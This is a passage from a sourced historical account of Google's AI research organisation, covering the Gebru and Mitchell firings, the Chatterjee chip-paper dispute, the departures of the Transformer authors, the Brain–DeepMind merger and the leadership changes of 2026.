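By 4 December more than 1,400 Google employees and 1,900 other people had signed an open letter of protest, whose demands included a commitment to academic freedom. The totals eventually reached about 2,700 employees and 4,300 others. Bengio wrote on Facebook that he was stunned and stood by Gebru, whom Google had removed without consulting him. The rest of her team wrote to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, asking for an apology, Gebru's reinstatement and Kacholia's reassignment.

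Pichai promised an investigation and wrote to staff that Google had to accept responsibility for the fact that a leading Black woman had "left Google unhappily". According to the Columbia Journalism Review, Gebru replied that Pichai had apologised for the effects of her departure, not for what the company had done.

Meanwhile Mitchell had written a script to collect notes from her company email account about incidents she considered discriminatory. Google suspended her on 20 January 2021, saying she had triggered a security system.

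On 18 February Google put Marian Croak, a vice president of engineering, in charge of all its work on responsible AI. Gebru had told Croak about the "Stochastic Parrots" paper the previous autumn, and Croak had asked for a copy. According to Silicon Republic, Croak now managed ten teams and reported directly to Dean. Her appointment removed the Ethical AI team from Bengio's management and from Google Brain's chain of command.

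Google fired Mitchell the next day. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2021), the company accused her of breaking its code of conduct and security policies by removing "confidential business-sensitive documents and private data of other employees". Mitchell's lawyers said Google had fired her after she raised concerns about race and gender equity.

These explanations are compatible, since Mitchell may have broken a security rule while gathering evidence for a valid complaint. Google did not publish its evidence against her, so outsiders cannot tell whether she took anything more sensitive than her own notes.

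### Changes to publication review

Google finished its investigation of Gebru's departure on the day it fired Mitchell, but NBC Boston reported that the company would not share the findings. Dean apologised to staff, saying the company had not "handled this situation with more sensitivity". He announced that progress on diversity would count in the performance reviews of senior executives, which was close to what Gebru had asked for in her email to Brain Women and Allies.

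He also promised to clarify how researchers got approval to publish, according to NDTV. The ordinary review was mainly meant to protect trade secrets, but Google had complicated the process by adding a second check. The Verge Today (2020) reported that researchers now had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before studying bias in Google's services, and that other "sensitive topics" included China, the oil industry and religion.

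This second check also affected papers by people outside the Ethical AI team. Nicholas Carlini, a Google researcher, complained in an internal email that company lawyers had altered a paper on large language models, playing down the problems it reported and removing references to Google's technology. He compared this to "Big Brother stepping in".

Dean's changes made the rules clearer without giving researchers much more freedom. A Google source told Simonite that projects on sensitive or commercial subjects would need more input from lawyers and product teams. Gebru had asked Google to identify reviewers to authors, but the new rules allowed more people to object to a paper.

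Bengio resigned on 6 April, and Zoubin Ghahramani took over his responsibilities. He did not mention Gebru or Mitchell in his farewell email, and he later joined Apple. The reorganisation had already made his job smaller (Grant, Eidelson and Bass, 2021, *Google AI research manager quits after two ousted from group*). People familiar with the matter told Reuters that the two dismissals had influenced him (*Google AI scientist Bengio resigns after colleagues' firings*).

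At least two engineers had already quit over Gebru's treatment. The organisers of the conference that had accepted her paper ended Google's sponsorship, and Luke Stark, a Canadian researcher on the social effects of AI, turned down a $60,000 grant. In May Dean admitted that Google had taken a "reputational hit" among people interested in AI ethics. That December Gebru founded the independent Distributed AI Research Institute, and in September 2026 she was one of the winners of the Right Livelihood Award.

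### Satrajit Chatterjee and the chip paper

In March 2022 Google fired Satrajit Chatterjee, another researcher who had argued with Dean's division over a paper. He was a senior engineering manager in Google Research, several levels below Dean, and had spent nearly two years disputing a chip design project led by Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini of Google Brain. Dean was one of their co-authors.

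The project aimed to arrange the large components of a chip so that the wires between them were short and did not crowd each other. Goldie and Mirhoseini trained a neural network to place the components one at a time. It received a score for each finished layout and learned to produce better ones. In 2020 they reported that it could match or beat human experts in under six hours, and Nature published a later version of the work in 2021.

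Google had asked Chatterjee's team to compare the method with its competitors. Chatterjee later sued, and alleged in his *Verified First Amended Complaint for Damages and Demand for Jury Trial* (2023) that the comparisons behind Google's claims were unfair. According to the complaint, the researchers had adjusted their own method for each design but left the commercial tools on default settings. More than a third of the runs with one of these tools had failed to finish, and the researchers had counted those as wins for Google. When his team corrected for such problems, he said, the results were "decidedly mixed".

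Chatterjee called this fraud, partly because Google was negotiating a cloud computing deal worth about $120 million with a company that made one of the competing tools. His evidence included an email in which Goldie wrote that the team had no evidence about whether the method worked on other kinds of chips, and that it was "safest not to make claims either way". Chatterjee took this as a sign that she was hiding something from a customer, but it could equally have been ordinary caution.

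Chatterjee and several colleagues wrote a rebuttal, "Stronger Baselines", which Google refused to publish. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean defended that decision in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), writing that an independent committee had found the rebuttal's conclusions "not scientifically backed by the experiments". Chatterjee alleged that people who worked under Dean had chaired the committee. If so, the committee was not fully independent, since Dean was an author of the paper that the rebuttal criticized.

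Google fired him after he said he would take the matter to Pichai and the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Google said he was "terminated with cause" but did not give the cause, according to Silicon UK's *Google Fires Senior Researcher In Latest AI Row*. Goldie told the New York Times that he had harassed her and Mirhoseini for years by spreading misinformation about them. His lawyer denied this and said he had wanted openness about the science, according to Inquirer's *Google faces internal battle over AI research on speeding chip design*.

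In July 2023 a California judge tentatively rejected Google's request to dismiss a fired AI engineer's claims of wrongful termination and whistleblower retaliation, as Bloomberg reported in *Fired Google AI Engineer's Whistleblower Lawsuit Moves Ahead* (2023). The ruling allowed the case to continue but did not decide whether Google had committed fraud or whether the engineer had harassed anyone.

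The scientific dispute continued separately. Nature investigated the paper and in September 2024 let it stand, with an addendum that described the method in more detail. But a team at the University of California, San Diego, retested Google's method on public chip designs in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023). The team later revised its paper to use a trained model that Google released in August 2024. On three designs, Google's method needed between 9% and 44% more wire than a commercial tool. In another test, it did worse than simulated annealing, a much older technique that makes random changes to a layout and keeps mostly the ones that help. Simulated annealing also took a fraction of the computing time.

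These tests support Chatterjee's technical argument much more than his accusation of fraud. In reply to an earlier version, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean objected that the San Diego team had skipped part of the training and used too little computing power. The team then changed its tests to meet both objections. Google uses the method to design its own AI chips, which shows that it works but not that it beats the alternatives. As of 2026 Google had not published results on the public designs that other researchers use for comparison.

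## The Transformer authors' departures and the merger with DeepMind

"Attention Is All You Need," Google's most influential AI paper, had eight authors, and seven of them had already left the company by the time it fired Chatterjee in March 2022. Noam Shazeer's first departure fits well with the common explanation that Google refused to release the chatbots their work had made possible, but most of the other departures do not.

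### The paper and its eight authors

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, a neural network that can process all the words of a training sentence at once. Most earlier language networks were recurrent, meaning that they read a sentence one word at a time and needed the result of each step before starting the next. Engineers therefore could not split the work on a sentence among many processors, and information about an early word had to pass through many steps to affect a late one. The Transformer uses a mechanism called self-attention, which calculates how much weight each word should give to every word in the sentence, then uses those weights to average information from the words. In a sentence about a dog that lost its ball, the weights can link "its" directly to "dog", however many words come between them.

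"Attention Is All You Need" reported that the large Transformer scored 28.4 in English-to-German translation on BLEU, a measure of how closely a machine's output matches human translations. A group of networks of the kind Google had built for Google Translate scored 26.3 and took about eight times as much computation to train. The large Transformer trained in three and a half days on one machine with eight graphics chips. The saving in computation probably mattered more than the two extra points, because it let researchers train much larger models.

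"Attention Is All You Need" had eight authors, only four of whom worked at Google Brain, though people often credit the Transformer to the group. Ashish Vaswani, Shazeer and Łukasz Kaiser were members, and Aidan Gomez, a University of Toronto student, worked on the paper there. Niki Parmar, Jakob Uszkoreit, Llion Jones and Illia Polosukhin belonged to other teams in Google Research. According to the paper's notes, all eight contributed equally. Uszkoreit first proposed replacing recurrent networks with self-attention, so the central idea came from outside Brain. Shazeer proposed the version of attention in the formula above.

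| Author | Team in 2017 | Left Google | Career after leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illia Polosukhin | Google Research | 2017 | Co-founded NEAR, an AI start-up that became a blockchain company |
| Aidan Gomez | Google Brain (student) | 2019 | Co-founded Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, and became its chief executive |
| Łukasz Kaiser | Google Brain | 2021 | Joined OpenAI as a researcher |
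| Jakob Uszkoreit | Google Research | 2021 | Co-founded Inceptive, which uses AI to design RNA medicines |
| Ashish Vaswani | Google Brain | 2021 | Co-founded Adept, then Essential AI |
| Niki Parmar | Google Research | 2021 | Co-founded Adept and Essential AI, then joined Anthropic |
| Noam Shazeer | Google Brain | 2021 | Co-founded Character.AI, returned to Google in August 2024, left for OpenAI in June 2026 |
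| Llion Jones | Google Research | 2023 | Co-founded Sakana AI, a research company in Tokyo |

### Shazeer and the chatbot Google would not release

Around 2018 Daniel De Freitas, a Google research engineer, began building a chatbot as a side project. Shazeer joined him later, according to Business Insider's summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation. They called it Meena. Google Brain described it publicly in January 2020 and reported that it scored 79% on a test that averaged how often its replies made sense and how often they were specific. People scored 86%, and the best rival chatbot scored 56%.

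The team wanted to give a limited number of outsiders access to Meena, as OpenAI had done with its GPT-2 language model. Google's leaders refused because they thought Meena fell short of the company's AI principles, ethical rules it had adopted in 2018 (9to5Google, 2023). In May 2021 Google announced a successor, LaMDA, and said it hoped to use the model in Search and its voice assistant, but still did not release it. Shazeer and De Freitas quit that year. Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening* links their resignations directly to the stalled release.

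Dean defended this caution even after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. That December, he told staff that Google had to move more conservatively than a small start-up because wrong answers could damage its reputation.

Shazeer and De Freitas founded Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional or famous characters. In August 2024 Google made a $2.7 billion deal with the company. Google hired Shazeer, De Freitas and some of their researchers and received a non-exclusive licence to the company's technology, while Character.AI remained a separate company, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Hires Google AI Veteran Noam Shazeer After $2.7B Character.AI Deal*. Shazeer became a technical leader of Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, alongside Dean and Oriol Vinyals.

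Google's safety concerns had some basis. In October 2024 Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI, its founders and Google, alleging that a Character.AI chatbot had contributed to her 14-year-old son's suicide. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle her case and several others. But Character.AI had offered its chatbots to teenagers, which was far riskier than the limited release the Meena team had asked for.

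Shazeer left Google again in June 2026, this time for OpenAI, where he was to lead research on model design. Reuters' *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI* (2026) called the move a surprise. In his announcement he made no complaint about Google and wrote that he was "incredibly proud" of the team there, according to Neowin's *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer is leaving for OpenAI* (2026). Google had been releasing chatbots for three years by then, so its earlier caution cannot explain his second departure.

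### Why the other authors left

Polosukhin and Gomez left before Google announced Meena. Polosukhin wanted to teach computers to write programs, and Gomez has said that large companies leave little room for inventing new products. Uszkoreit moved into biology. Jones stayed until 2023, after Google had released its own chatbot, and complained about bureaucracy when he left.

Vaswani and Parmar left for reasons closer to Shazeer's. They wanted to put models into use outside a research laboratory, and they started Adept to build AI that could operate ordinary software for people. Kaiser moved to a competitor.

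Google's refusal to release chatbots therefore explains Shazeer's first departure, and perhaps partly Vaswani's and Parmar's. Google was also slow to turn research into new products, while investors were eager to fund people who had helped invent the Transformer. Together, these explain more of the eight departures. A head of Brain could have done something about Google's slowness but very little about investors' eagerness.

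### Two laboratories doing the same work

Google paid about $650 million for DeepMind, and its co-founder Demis Hassabis continued to run it from London. Brain and DeepMind had separate managers, staff and computing budgets. Alba and Love (2023) reported in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* that people inside Google generally thought of DeepMind as a place for ideas that might never reach a product. Brain, by contrast, had worked with product teams almost from the start.

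This division made less sense once both laboratories were building large language models. In March 2022 DeepMind reported that Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion connections, outperformed an earlier DeepMind model that was four times its size and had taken the same amount of computation to train. Chinchilla was trained on more than four times as much text. DeepMind concluded that most large models were too big for the amount of text used to train them, and recommended training on about 20 word fragments per connection.

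Within a week, Google Research announced PaLM, which had 540 billion connections and was trained on 780 billion word fragments. By DeepMind's rule, a model of that size needed more than ten times as much text. PaLM did better than Chinchilla on many tests, but took about four times as much computation to train. Its builders had probably started too early to use DeepMind's result. A single laboratory might have found the better balance between model size and text before committing so many chips to PaLM.

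Dean told Latent Space in 2026 that he had written a one-page memo arguing against dividing computing power, good people and ideas among several model projects. He thought this was stupid when Google could combine them in one project. The criticism also applied to his own division, since some of the competing projects were inside Brain and Google Research.

Google's managers declared a "code red" in late 2022 because they feared ChatGPT threatened the company's search business. In March 2023, Google opened Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA, to the public. Workers told Bloomberg that Google was compromising on preventing misinformation and other harms to catch up.

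The merger took months to prepare. In February 2023 Alphabet said it would stop counting DeepMind among its speculative investments and include it in general corporate costs. When the merger came, Hassabis (2023) wrote in *Announcing Google DeepMind* that he, Dean, Pichai and James Manyika, a senior vice president, had been coordinating their efforts "over recent months". He said the new laboratory needed to work faster and make decisions more simply.

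### Who gained authority in the merger

Pichai and Hassabis announced the merger publicly on 20 April 2023 in *Google DeepMind*, a post made up of their messages to staff. Pichai praised the two groups' "collective accomplishments", listing DeepMind's AlphaGo and AlphaFold together with Brain's TensorFlow and distillation without saying which group had done what.

| Person | Before the merger | After the merger |
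|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis | Chief executive of DeepMind, reporting to Pichai | Chief executive of Google DeepMind, reporting to Pichai |
| Jeff Dean | Head of Google Research, including Brain, reporting to Pichai | Google's chief scientist, reporting to Pichai |
| Koray Kavukcuoglu | Vice president of research at DeepMind, under Hassabis | Leader of research at Google DeepMind, under Hassabis |
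| Zoubin Ghahramani | Head of Brain, under Dean | Member of the research leadership, reporting to Kavukcuoglu |
| Eli Collins | Vice president in Google Research | Vice president of product, on Hassabis's leadership team |
| James Manyika | Head of Technology & Society, reporting to Pichai | Same post, and head of Google Research |

The merger favored DeepMind's leaders. Hassabis ran the combined laboratory, and Kavukcuoglu led its research and a new scientific board that oversaw the direction of the work. Ghahramani moved from one level below Pichai's direct reports to two. Collins was the only person from Google's side whom Hassabis named as joining his leadership team.

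Pichai described Dean's new post as "elevated". Two people familiar with the reorganisation told Alba and Love that Dean was moving out of management and would not oversee large teams. "Elevated" fits his grander title and his role advising both Google Research and Google DeepMind, but it is misleading about his authority. The people he had managed now worked for Hassabis or Manyika, and he had lost direct control of hiring, budgets and publication review.

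He still had considerable technical influence. Pichai put him in charge of Google's most important AI projects, beginning with the models that became Gemini, and he helped choose the members of the scientific board. The job resembled his role as a Senior Fellow before 2018, when he led mostly through his reputation.

Work on responsible AI at first stayed in Google Research, under Manyika. In April 2024, Pichai announced in *Building for our AI future* that these teams would also move to Google DeepMind, to be closer to the people building the models. The move put Hassabis in charge of much of the work that had set off the disputes of 2020 and 2021.

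### The changes of August 2026

Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, and it did well enough that OpenAI declared its own code red. But Google missed its June 2026 launch date for Gemini 3.5 Pro, and then a later date in July. In one week that June, Shazeer left Google for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who had shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis, left for Anthropic.

On 5 August Google announced that Hassabis was giving up daily control of Google DeepMind. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis both gave his new titles as chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, though some reports mentioned only the first. Cai reported for Reuters that the second title was newly created, so Hassabis did not inherit Dean's post as chief scientist of Google. He also continued to run Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company, and a Google spokesperson told Cai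 that he would have few direct reports.

Kavukcuoglu took over as senior vice president, reporting to Pichai. According to Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025), Pichai had already made him Google's chief AI architect in June 2025, a job in which he reported to Pichai while still reporting to Hassabis as DeepMind's chief technology officer. He moved from London to California for the job.

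Peers argued in *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession* that the news meant little because Kavukcuoglu already ran the laboratory day to day. Hassabis's own message supports this, since he wrote that Gemini was in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and his colleagues, "as they have been for a while".

In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), three DeepMind engineers said that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters and that a laboratory without its own chief executive would be less independent. A Google spokesperson denied this and said that DeepMind would keep its research autonomy and that much of its leadership would stay in London.

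Peers was probably right about daily management, and the engineers were probably right about independence. Hassabis had led the laboratory as its chief executive since 2010, while Kavukcuoglu leads it as one of Pichai's senior vice presidents. Kavukcuoglu gave his first interview in the role to The Information that autumn and was still in charge in early December 2026. By then Google had released several Gemini 4 models, one of which Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI systems, had ranked third in the world in November.

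Dean's departure became public on the same day as Hassabis's move. A Google spokesperson told Axios that the two were not connected (*Google's AI leadership shuffle*, 2026). Search Engine Roundtable quoted Dean as writing that the next day would be his last after 27 years at Google, which he had watched grow from 25 people to more than 190,000.

In his message, Pichai named only Dean and Sanjay Ghemawat as leaving to start a company. *Google DeepMind shakeup* (Constantin, 2026) pointed out that the website of the company, Discovery Loop, listed two more founders, Quoc Le and Vinyals. Vinyals wrote that "the same person who brought me in" had persuaded him to leave. Shazeer had already left, so Google had lost all three of Gemini's technical leaders in two months.

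Dean told the New York Times that working outside a public company would let the founders make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). He kept ties to Google, as Alphabet was a founding investor in Discovery Loop and agreed to supply it with computing power.

Google signed a deal in April 2026 that let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful purpose. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at DeepMind, spent months arguing against it inside the company and tried to enlist Dean's help, then resigned in June. Dean had publicly opposed mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, but he has not cited the deal as a reason for leaving.

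Discovery Loop started with no office and no employees beyond its founders. By 2 December it had raised $1.2 billion in its first major funding round, as BNN Bloomberg (2026) reported.
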